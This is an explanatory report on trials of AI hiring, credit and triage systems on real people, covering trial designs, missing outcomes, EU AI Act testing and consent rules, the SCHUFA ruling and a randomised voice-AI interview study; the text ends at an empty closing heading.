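# Trials of AI hiring, credit and triage systems on real people

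## How a trial on real applicants works and what it risks

Employers, lenders and hospitals use AI systems to rank job applicants, score borrowers and sort patients by urgency. Developers usually test such a system first on stored data, meaning past cases with known results. A field trial tests the system during real decisions about people. The output is the score, rank, category, recommendation or refusal that the system produces for a person. The reviewer is the human who sees the output and may depart from it, such as a recruiter, loan officer, nurse or caseworker. Unlike an error on stored data, a wrong score in a field trial can lose someone a job, a loan or an early place in the treatment queue.

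### From application to decision

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics, a company that built screening tools for large employers, screened job applications. Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turned each applicant's gameplay into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend", and the employer then chose whom to interview. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

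People can influence this process well before the system scores an applicant. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The employer's choice of those employees therefore shaped every later output. The choice of cut-off also shapes later outputs. After the system scores an applicant, people can still act in three ways, which differ mainly in timing.

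A reviewer overrides the system by deciding against its output before that output takes effect. For example, a recruiter reads the file, disagrees with the score and invites the applicant anyway, so the error does not affect the applicant. A reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect, and it gets harder over time because the employer may have filled the post. Stopping the trial protects people the system has not yet scored, but it helps those already refused only if somebody also reopens their cases.

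A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before the trial, under which the organisers pause or end it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals with language models in clinical and research software, recommends limited rollouts with stopping rules wherever outputs directly influence what users do. Writing the condition down early matters because people who have invested in a trial can nearly always find a reason to continue it.

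The power to override a system's recommendation does little good if reviewers don't have time to use it. Each position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Even at that pace, reading the applications for one position would take about 21 hours. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. A reviewer who does read an application may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

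### Three ways of connecting output to decision

In a shadow run the system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody who decides sees or uses the scores. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report one from a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a held-back fifth of the stored data it reached an AUC of 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one; coin-tossing gives 0.50.)

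From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on new patients. The clinicians treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions, so the model's errors could not affect anyone's care. The AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, 387 of them wrongly. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in raised the AUC to about 0.85, while correcting for the new patients' younger age hardly helped. A retrained version reached 0.91 on a second batch of new patients. A test on stored data could not have exposed the fault, because the stored images were all in the old format.

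Shadow runs are limited because nobody reacts to the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that hiding the system's outputs removed the risk of automation bias. Hiding them also made it impossible to measure that bias. Many teams also learn less from a shadow run than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 shadow runs and found that most reported technical accuracy measures, while far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established on the spot.

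In an advisory trial, a reviewer sees the system's output and then decides. The trial can show how often reviewers override the output, whether it changes their decisions, and whether the changed decisions are better. It gives only indirect evidence about the system on its own, because the results also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Whether a trial is advisory also needs to be checked against what reviewers do. If recruiters open only the recommended files, the trial is advisory only for those applicants, and the rest are rejected without human review.

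In an automatic trial, the system's output takes effect without a reviewer's decision. Only this design directly shows how the system performs alone, including what happens to people whom a reviewer would have refused. The organisers cannot learn which mistakes a reviewer would have caught unless they add a second group whose cases go to humans. Because no reviewer can override an output before it takes effect, only later reversal and the stopping rule protect the people in the trial. Organisers can mix the designs within one trial. For example, a lender might let approvals through automatically and send every refusal to a loan officer.

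### Two kinds of error and the missing outcomes

A system that selects people can make two kinds of error. A wrongful refusal turns away, or ranks too low, someone who should have been accepted or given priority, while a wrongful acceptance lets through, or ranks too high, someone who should not have been. Raising the cut-off produces fewer wrongful acceptances but more wrongful refusals. Kwong and colleagues set their cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, and accepted more false alarms, because they considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful.

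In hiring and lending, wrongful acceptances are also easier to see than wrongful refusals. Suppose a system passes 400 of 1,000 applicants and 80% of them do well. The employer can count 320 good hires and 80 wrongful acceptances, but it can't tell how many of the other 600 would have done well, because they never started work. If 30% of them would have, the system turned away 180 good applicants and found only 64% of the 500 in the pool. If the share were 10%, it would have turned away 60, and at 60% it would have turned away 360, more than the 320 it found. The employer's records would be the same in all three cases.

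Some applicants' outcomes are never observed. Statisticians call these missing outcomes or selective labels. The second name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper whose main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge lets the defendant go. The problem remains when testing moves from stored data to a field trial. In a shadow run, human decisions determine whose outcomes are observed, and in an automatic trial, the system's decisions do.

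Lenders have studied the gap between test results and real performance the longest. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that testing a credit model on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is, because an earlier model already picked those borrowers as the least risky. Lenders can address this directly by accepting some people regardless of their score. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that accepted 39,579 applications, refused 18,047, and gave loans to another 1,967 customers without scoring them. The default rate in that last group was 1.7 times the rate among accepted borrowers. The lender loses money on some of these loans, and the borrowers who default are left with debts they can't afford.

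A lender can instead look at how refused applicants manage their other debts, which is cheaper than a trial. More than 90% of the applicants in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), approved or not, had at least one loan product on their credit report. This evidence is imperfect, since a person may repay a card and default on a mortgage, but it is better than having no repayment data on refused applicants.

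Employers have no such file on the people they turn away. Li and colleagues used records from a Fortune 500 firm, which showed who received and accepted a job offer only among applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. They estimated the outcomes for other applicants from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. By that estimate, the firm would have hired 32% of the people a conventional prediction model picked for interview, compared with 10% of those its recruiters picked. The method assumes that the recruiters knew nothing relevant beyond the data. Li and colleagues find this plausible at the firm, where recruiters chose whom to interview from résumés alone, without meeting applicants. It would be much less plausible in triage, where a nurse can see how ill a patient looks.

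Overrides make this sort of estimate harder. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender whose staff reject applicants with a court judgment for debt even though the model has approved them. If the model's data do not include the judgment, no statistical correction based on those data can remove this difference between refused and accepted applicants. A reviewer may well be right to override the model, but the people running the trial can learn from the override only if the reviewer records the reason.

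### What random assignment adds

If an employer introduces a scoring system in May and its new hires do better than last year's, the cause may be the system or a better crop of applicants. A trial can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people, cases or reviewers to groups, called arms. For example, recruiters might see the score for applications in one arm but not in the other. Because assignment is random, the arms are alike on average, even in qualities that nobody measured.

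This also gets around part of the missing-outcomes problem. Suppose a trial has two arms of 1,000 applicants each, again with invented numbers. Recruiters working alone pass 400 people, of whom 300 do well. Recruiters who see the score also pass 400, of whom 320 do well. Nobody knows how many good applicants are in each arm, but random assignment makes that number, G, about the same in both. The recruiters therefore refuse G − 300 good applicants in the first arm and G − 320 in the second, a difference of about 20 whatever G is. So the trial can show that using the score prevented about 20 of these refusals, although the total number of good applicants refused in either arm stays unknown.

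Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, generalize this argument and apply it to an advisory trial in a Dane County, Wisconsin, court. In about 1,900 bail hearings, the trial randomly determined whether the judge saw a computer-generated recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 24.5% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the judge's error rate stayed the same.

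No arm of the trial tested the algorithm acting alone, so the same data give only a range for how its error rates could compare with the judge's. That range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. These conclusions assume that the recommendation affects the person only through the decision. Organisers can break this assumption by accident, for example if a recruiter tells an applicant about a low score and unsettles them before the interview.

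### What people in a trial stand to lose

A field trial often benefits some people and harms others. An applicant rejected by a faulty version gains nothing from the corrected one, which benefits later applicants, the employer and the vendor. Volunteers in a drug trial may at least hope that the drug works for them, whereas job applicants are there to get a job and may not know that a trial is under way.

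The organisers cannot always undo the harm caused by a wrong output. They can reopen a loan application, but they cannot easily dismiss the person who was hired instead, or undo the hour that a patient with a worsening infection spent waiting. Delay also harms job applicants, because a longer spell of unemployment itself lowers the chance of later interviews, according to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

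A trial that relies on complaints will also find few of its wrongful refusals, because refused applicants rarely learn why they failed and often cannot tell whether a person or a program turned them down. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers behind the pymetrics study, describes such tools as "opaque to the public".

The remaining risk is that a faulty model repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a tired recruiter makes different mistakes on different files. The Stanford-led study by Bommasani and colleagues gives the best measure so far of how far this repetition can reach. The researchers analysed records of systems in ordinary use from December 2018 to December 2022, and did not assign applicants to groups as they would in a trial. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people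 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The researchers first looked for racial disparities, using the standard of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A position shows adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 10.62% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%. About 40,800 more applications would have gone forward if the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the same rate as the most selected group. An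 organiser who checks only a trial's pooled results could miss a disparity of this size.

The researchers then measured how often the same person was rejected for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all, and of those who applied to ten, 4%. For a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected four times out of four and fewer than one in 5,000 would be rejected ten times out of ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which allows for the positions' differing rejection rates. This is partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so people who applied again in that time were judged on the same results. In an earlier experiment, other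 economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

Applying more widely would have improved an applicant's chances. The researchers had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52. But a person would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

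The researchers, like others who evaluate these systems, had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were wrongful. They also did not know how employers used the recommendations. The data come from a single vendor with an unusual, game-based method, which may not resemble tools that read résumés. The finding about repeated rejections still matters for any trial of a shared product, because an employer testing one sees only its own applicants and cannot tell that other firms are rejecting the same people based on the same games.

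## European rules for testing high-risk AI on real people

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The recruitment entry covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The credit entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The triage entry covers systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for sending out ambulances, or rank emergency patients. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot argue this if the system profiles people, as tools that score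 applicants normally do.

The provider is the company or body that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the employer, bank or hospital that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must normally assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 (amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*) allows a provider to test the system on real people before that point. If the provider meets every condition, the Act does not treat the test as putting the system on the market. Practices the Act prohibits are also banned in tests.

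### The conditions, applied to a hiring test

In a hypothetical case, a software company wants to test a new ranking tool with a supermarket chain that has 500 applicants for 10 store manager jobs. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The company first writes a real-world testing plan, which describes the test's aims and methods, the places and people it covers, how long it lasts and how it will be monitored. The Act's definition of the plan does not mention a stopping rule, but the monitoring section is the obvious place for one. The company could commit to pausing the test if the tool's selection rate for any group falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

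The company then sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test can therefore begin without any official having read the plan. Any ethical review that other laws require is still compulsory. Such reviews will protect hospital patients more often than job applicants, because employers seldom need ethical approval to try out software.

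The company must also register the test in an EU database. Under Article 71, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it, so applicants cannot look up which employers are testing which tools. The authorities could notice from the entries that several chains are testing the same product on overlapping groups of applicants, which a single employer could not see.

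A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The limit protects applicants from a test that never finishes, but it leaves little time to learn whether the tool picks good managers. A year is long enough to fill ten posts, but someone hired in the third month would have at most ten months in the job before the test ended.

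People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. In the hiring test, this could mean offering an alternative format to applicants who use a screen reader, and checking that the tool does not mark people down for a career break caused by illness. The condition does not mention financial need, so an applicant who has been out of work for a year gets no special protection from it, although they may find it hardest to turn down a test.

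Both companies must assign people with the necessary competence, training, capacity and authority to oversee the test. The chain therefore needs recruiters who can invite a low-ranked applicant without asking the software company, and who have time to find one. At five minutes a file, reading all 500 applications takes about 42 hours. A later section examines the evidence on whether reviewers with enough time catch a system's mistakes.

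The software company must give the chain instructions for using the tool, and the two must sign an agreement on who is responsible for what. In a hiring test, the agreement should specify who contacts an applicant whom the tool has ranked too low, because the software company can correct the rank but only the chain can offer an interview.

The company must report any serious incident, and must either fix the cause at once or suspend or end the test. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool would therefore count, but a single wrongful refusal for some other reason probably would not. This makes the incident rule a poor substitute for a stopping rule based on error rates.

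The company is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law. A rejected applicant may struggle to win compensation, because they might have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. Organisers can't count wrongful refusals because they lack outcomes for the people refused, and the same gap could stop an applicant from proving that a refusal was wrongful.

### What reversal means once the employer has filled the post

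The remaining condition on the tool itself is that its predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A recruiter can disregard a low rank by overriding it. Reversal is harder, because once the chain has signed contracts with ten managers, it can correct another applicant's rank but has no job left to give her.

The Act does not define "effectively", which can be read in two ways. On the lenient reading, only the output needs to be reversible, so the chain could delete the low rank, read the file again and consider the applicant for its next vacancy. That is easy to do, but it offers little to someone who wanted this job. On the strict reading, reversal has to restore the applicant's chance of getting this job.

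The strict reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The European Commission's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the safeguards by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals", and correcting a score later does not undo those consequences. If this reading is right, the chain must not make a result final until a person has checked it. It could hold back all offers and rejections until recruiters have read the low-ranked files and applicants have had, say, ten days to ask for a review. But the strongest candidates would also have to wait, and some would take other jobs.

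Protecting applicants is easier for a firm that hires continuously. If the chain recruits 50 cashiers a month, it can reserve a few of next month's posts for people whose reviews succeed. A firm with a single vacancy can't do this, so it has to provide all the protection before it makes an offer.

Article 60 expressly covers decisions by the system, so it does not rule out a trial in which the system decides automatically. But an automatic rejection would need the same delay before it took effect. A bank can often reopen a loan application and offer the same terms, although the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. In emergency triage, reversing a decision an hour later may be useless, so the nurse must be able to override the output immediately.

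### Whether an applicant can refuse freely

Everyone who takes part in a test must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests. Under Article 61, the organisers must tell participants that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. They must also explain how to ask for the AI system's decision to be reversed. The organisers must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy.

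One objection is that someone who needs the job cannot refuse freely, even if nobody threatens them. A person who has been unemployed for eight months may see the consent form as the first test of whether they are cooperative. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered consent to data processing from current or future employees problematic because they are unlikely to give it freely. Recital 141 makes clear that consent to a test is legally separate from consent to data processing, but the pressure on the applicant is the same in both cases.

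Organisers can argue that offering an equal route without AI removes the pressure. The Board accepted a similar exception for cases where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example was an employer who lets a crew film in the office and gives equivalent desks elsewhere to employees who do not want to appear on camera. One recruitment trial, described in the next section, similarly let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer.

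For this reply to work, the two routes must be equal. Applicants who refuse should compete for the same posts and get an answer by the same date. Recruiters should also not know who refused, which is difficult to hide when most files carry a score and a few do not. If the chain randomly withholds the score for half of the applicants who consented, a file without a score no longer shows that its owner refused. The chain can then keep the consent forms from the recruiters.

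An equal route of this kind answers most of the objection that consent is not freely given. But applicants still have to believe that they will be treated equally if they refuse, and the refusal rate will not show whether they do. If almost everybody agrees to take part, they may be comfortable with the tool or afraid to say no.

Requiring consent can also bias the test results, and an equal route for those who decline can make this worse, because more people may refuse when refusing is easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 500 applicants consent, 200 refuse, and both groups contain the same share of qualified people. The tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants who consented. It would wrongly reject 25% of the qualified applicants who refused, perhaps because more of them have unusual work histories. The test would measure an error rate of 10%, but the rate for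 all qualified applicants would be 16%. The bias could also run the other way. Because the Act does not require consent for ordinary use after launch, the tool will then score the kind of people who stayed out of the test.

Randomly assigning the people who consent gives a fair comparison between applicants with and without a score, but only among those who agreed to take part. Withdrawals can distort the results further. If applicants learn their scores during the test, those with low scores have the most reason to withdraw and ask for their data to be deleted. The organisers would then lose the cases in which they could have found wrongful refusals.

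The obvious remedy, a shadow run that scores all 500 applications without affecting anyone, may also need consent. The Act defines real-world testing by its setting and purpose, regardless of whether anyone uses the outputs, and contains no general exemption for shadow runs. At a minimum, organisers should report how many people refused and, where data protection law permits, compare their qualifications and work histories with those of the participants.

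### Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

A provider can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises and advises companies while they develop a product. A sandbox may include tests on real people, which must still meet the conditions of Article 60, including consent. These tests differ from those outside a sandbox mainly in what the authority does and what the provider gets in return.

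| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The authority advises on risks and on how to comply | The authority assesses the plan and can inspect without warning |
| Reports | The authority writes an exit report on each project and an annual report on the sandbox | The provider tells the authority the final outcome |
| Fines | None under the AI Act if the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | Ordinary penalties apply |
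| Liability | The provider is liable for damage | The provider is liable for damage |
| Data protection authority | Takes part whenever the system processes personal data | Has no set role in approving the test, but still enforces data protection law |
| Duration | The plan sets it, and the authority can waive the six-month limit | Six months, with one extension of up to six |

A provider can use the exit report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The public may learn less from it, because the authority can publish it only if the provider agrees. The annual report, or at least an abstract of it, is public. No comparable report is published for tests outside a sandbox, so a vendor could end a failed hiring test without other employers hearing of it.

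The protection from fines is limited, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a provider puts a system on the market, and a provider that is still testing has few duties to break. The Act extends the protection to other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision. Lawyers disagree about whether it can stop a data protection authority from imposing a fine under data protection law.

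The data protection authority's role matters in all three fields because ranking applicants, scoring borrowers and sorting patients all require personal data. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), requires national authorities to involve the data protection authority in supervising how a sandbox project uses personal data. Outside a sandbox, a provider that wants the data protection authority's view before the test starts has to ask for it.

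Sandboxes also have a special rule for reusing personal data collected for another purpose. It covers systems that serve certain public interests, such as public health, so it could cover triage but would rarely cover a private employer's recruitment. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), this processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. A hospital could therefore use the rule for a shadow run on existing patient records, but not for a trial in which nurses act on the scores.

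So far, sandboxes have a clearer record of giving advice than of testing on people. Spain finished the EU's first AI sandbox in June 2026, after spending about €4.3 million and receiving 44 applications. According to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026), participants were trained on the law, adapted their systems and had their compliance checked. None of these phases was a field trial. The project's guidance may help companies comply, but the announcement gave no results on how any system treated applicants, borrowers or patients.

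The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and lenders, launched a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing in 2025. Firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system work with the regulator on how to test and monitor it in live conditions. The scheme creates no separate legal regime for tests, so firms stay bound by existing financial rules, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Unlike the EU rules, the scheme itself does not require each participant to consent. This makes it easier to test a credit model on a representative group of borrowers, but gives those borrowers less say over whether they take part. The scheme covers only financial services, whereas Article 60 also applies to employers and hospitals.

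### The rules in force in December 2026

Article 60, which sets the testing rules, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, did not postpone it but widened it to cover products such as medical devices, which can include triage software. Providers of medical devices must also follow the separate rules on testing them.

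The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. For the uses in Annex III, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028. Member states also have an extra year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027.

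These dates give vendors an incentive to release a tool rather than test it under the AI Act's rules. On a plain reading, a vendor that tests a hiring tool in December 2026 needs a plan, approval and every participant's consent, but one that declares the same tool finished and sells it does not face the high-risk duties for another year. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both vendors. Tools already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

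According to the Greek news site newmoney, the Commission has adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which sets detailed, binding common rules for how member states establish and supervise sandboxes. In April, before these rules existed, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned that providers might pick the country with the least strict sandbox. Common rules should reduce that risk, but national authorities will still differ in staff and money.

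Article 60 requires the Commission to specify what a testing plan must contain. These rules are separate from the sandbox rules, which rest on Article 58, as the European Data Protection Supervisor noted in its comments on the draft (EDPS, 2026). As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted the rules for testing plans. Until it does, providers have only the Act's short definition to work from, and national authorities may expect different levels of detail on matters such as error rates and stopping rules.

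In early December, the member states also agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. These include procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The principles are only a recommendation, so they do not require anyone to adopt such procedures.

### When a score counts as a decision

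Data protection law sets a further limit, which does not depend on the AI Act's dates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid this rule by supplying only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else.

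SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind their score and for the deletion of incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The dispute reached a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

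The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the borrower could lack protection, because the agency could say that it decides nothing, while the bank might be unable to explain a score that it did not calculate. In that case, the agency needs one of three legal grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the ground is a contract or consent, the person must also be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

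The Court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so frequent agreement between score and decision matters. But agreement alone doesn't prove strong reliance, since loan officers who read every file may still agree with an accurate score. Organisers of an advisory trial should therefore record which files reviewers opened, how long they spent on them and why they decided as they did, because it will be hard to show that a person made the decisions without these records.

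The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to a vendor if employers treat its "do not recommend" as a rejection. The applicant's consent to the AI Act test would then not be enough, because the AI Act and the GDPR treat consent separately. The vendor would also need the applicant's explicit consent to the automated decision, or another ground the GDPR allows for making it.

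## Job interviews by an AI or a human, with a human deciding

An employer can have an AI system interview applicants and still leave the hiring decisions to its recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. From 7 March to 7 June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. The 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to three arms. An AI voice agent called Anna interviewed applicants by phone in the AI arm (40,103 applications), a recruiter interviewed them in the human arm (13,557), and applicants could pick either in the choice arm (13,396).

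### From interview to offer

Some applicants walked into a recruitment office, where the firm invited everyone eligible to an interview. The rest applied online, and an algorithm scored them on signs of engagement, such as valid contact details and replies to messages. The firm never contacted those who scored below a low threshold. This filtering happened before random assignment, so it could not distort the comparison between the arms. But it means that, among online applicants, humans made decisions only about those who had passed an automatic filter.

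A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, including the applicant's location, work history and pay expectations. Recruiters followed a structured guide but could adapt their follow-up questions, and the voice agent used the same guide. At the start of each call, the agent said that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the final decision.

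Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of about 30 minutes, which graded their written English on six levels and their analytical skills from 0 to 100. They had to take the test to get an offer. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether the applicant was good enough.

The firm had a steady supply of openings, so applicants did not compete for a fixed number of posts. If they had, every extra offer in the AI arm would have left one fewer for the other arms, and the comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of AI interviews.

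Recruiters knew whether a person or the voice agent had conducted each interview. In the human arm, the recruiter who interviewed the applicant also made the decision. In the AI arm, a scheduling algorithm assigned the file to a recruiter who had not conducted the interview. The arms therefore differed both in who asked the questions and in whether the interviewer made the decision. An additional arm, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have shown how much each difference contributed.

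### Offers, job starts and retention

The AI arm did better on all three of the main outcomes.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human arm | AI arm | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

In a survey of the firm's recruiters after the trial, 48% predicted that the applicants Anna interviewed would have lower retention, and only 13% correctly predicted higher retention.

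The comparison counts every application assigned to an arm, so it includes the failed calls that a count of completed interviews would leave out. The voice agent crashed or stalled in 7% of AI interviews with a transcript, and applicants refused to keep talking to an AI in another 5%. The AI arm still did better.

Because assignment was random, the retention figures also help estimate wrongful refusals. Per 1,000 applications, about 8 more people who could have lasted a month in the job were refused or lost in the human arm than in the AI arm (margin of error roughly 4 to 12). The AI arm also had about 2 more offers per 1,000 applications that did not lead to a month's work.

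A month is a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry where many people leave within a year. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the study, adds that hired workers' productivity did not decline. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

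Applicants in the two arms rated their experience similarly, though they found the AI interviews less natural. They rated their likelihood of recommending the firm at 8.97 out of 10 in the AI arm and 8.84 in the human arm, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 3% in the AI arm and 6% in the human arm reported gender discrimination, but the second figure is based on only 22 people. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI interviewer may well have been less willing to do so.

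### What the human decision protects

The voice agent gave recruiters a recording and a transcript but no score or recommendation, so they had no AI verdict to override or to follow out of automation bias. If the agent misheard an answer, the recruiter could listen to the recording. The firm told recruiters to apply the same criteria in every arm of the trial.

Recruiters gave less weight to AI interviews than to human ones. Among walk-in applicants, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview rating went with a 9.1-point higher chance of an offer in the human arm and a 4.4-point higher chance in the AI arm. Recruiters in the AI arm also relied more on the English test, although this shift was not statistically significant when Jabarian and Henkel included online applicants. Giving interviews less weight disadvantages applicants who speak well but do badly on written tests, though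 some caution is reasonable when a recruiter has only heard a recording.

The protection is weaker at the interview itself, because recruiters can judge only what the questions bring out. Suppose an applicant mentions a two-year gap in her work history. A curious interviewer asks about it and learns that she was caring for a parent while running the family shop. If the voice agent moves on to the next topic instead, the recruiter hears only about the gap, and replaying the recording won't reveal the reason for it.

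On average, the voice agent seems to have collected more information than the recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Jabarian and Henkel argue that its more consistent questioning gave recruiters better evidence. This explanation is less certain than the hiring results, because transcripts were available for only about 14% of applications in the human arm, compared with 68% in the AI arm. The comparison could be misleading if the human interviews without transcripts differed from those with them. Some groups could also do worse despite an average gain, such as applicants whose accents the speech recognition handles badly.

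The AI seemed more thorough partly because it ended fewer interviews early. About 25% of human-led interviews stopped because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, compared with about 7% of AI-led interviews. Human interviewers were rejecting more people during the conversation, while the voice agent left more of these decisions to the recruiter who reviewed the file.

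The claim that a human always decides is weakest for the remaining 7%. When an AI interview ends because the applicant seems to live too far away, that is close to a rejection by the AI, since only people who complete the interview can take the compulsory test. The same applies to crashed calls. A human decides these cases only if somebody also checks the short and broken recordings and calls back the applicants who deserve another chance.

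Such checks take time, and recruiters already took longer over AI interviews. Among online applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days in the AI arm and 2.6 days in the human arm. The extra time recruiters took more than cancelled out the time saved by faster scheduling. This gives employers a reason to shorten the human review or let software summarise the recordings, which would reintroduce automation bias.

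According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, two studies found that applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection. But these reactions are poor evidence that the review corrects mistakes, because a manager who approves every rejection might reassure applicants just as well.

### Whether opting out can count against an applicant

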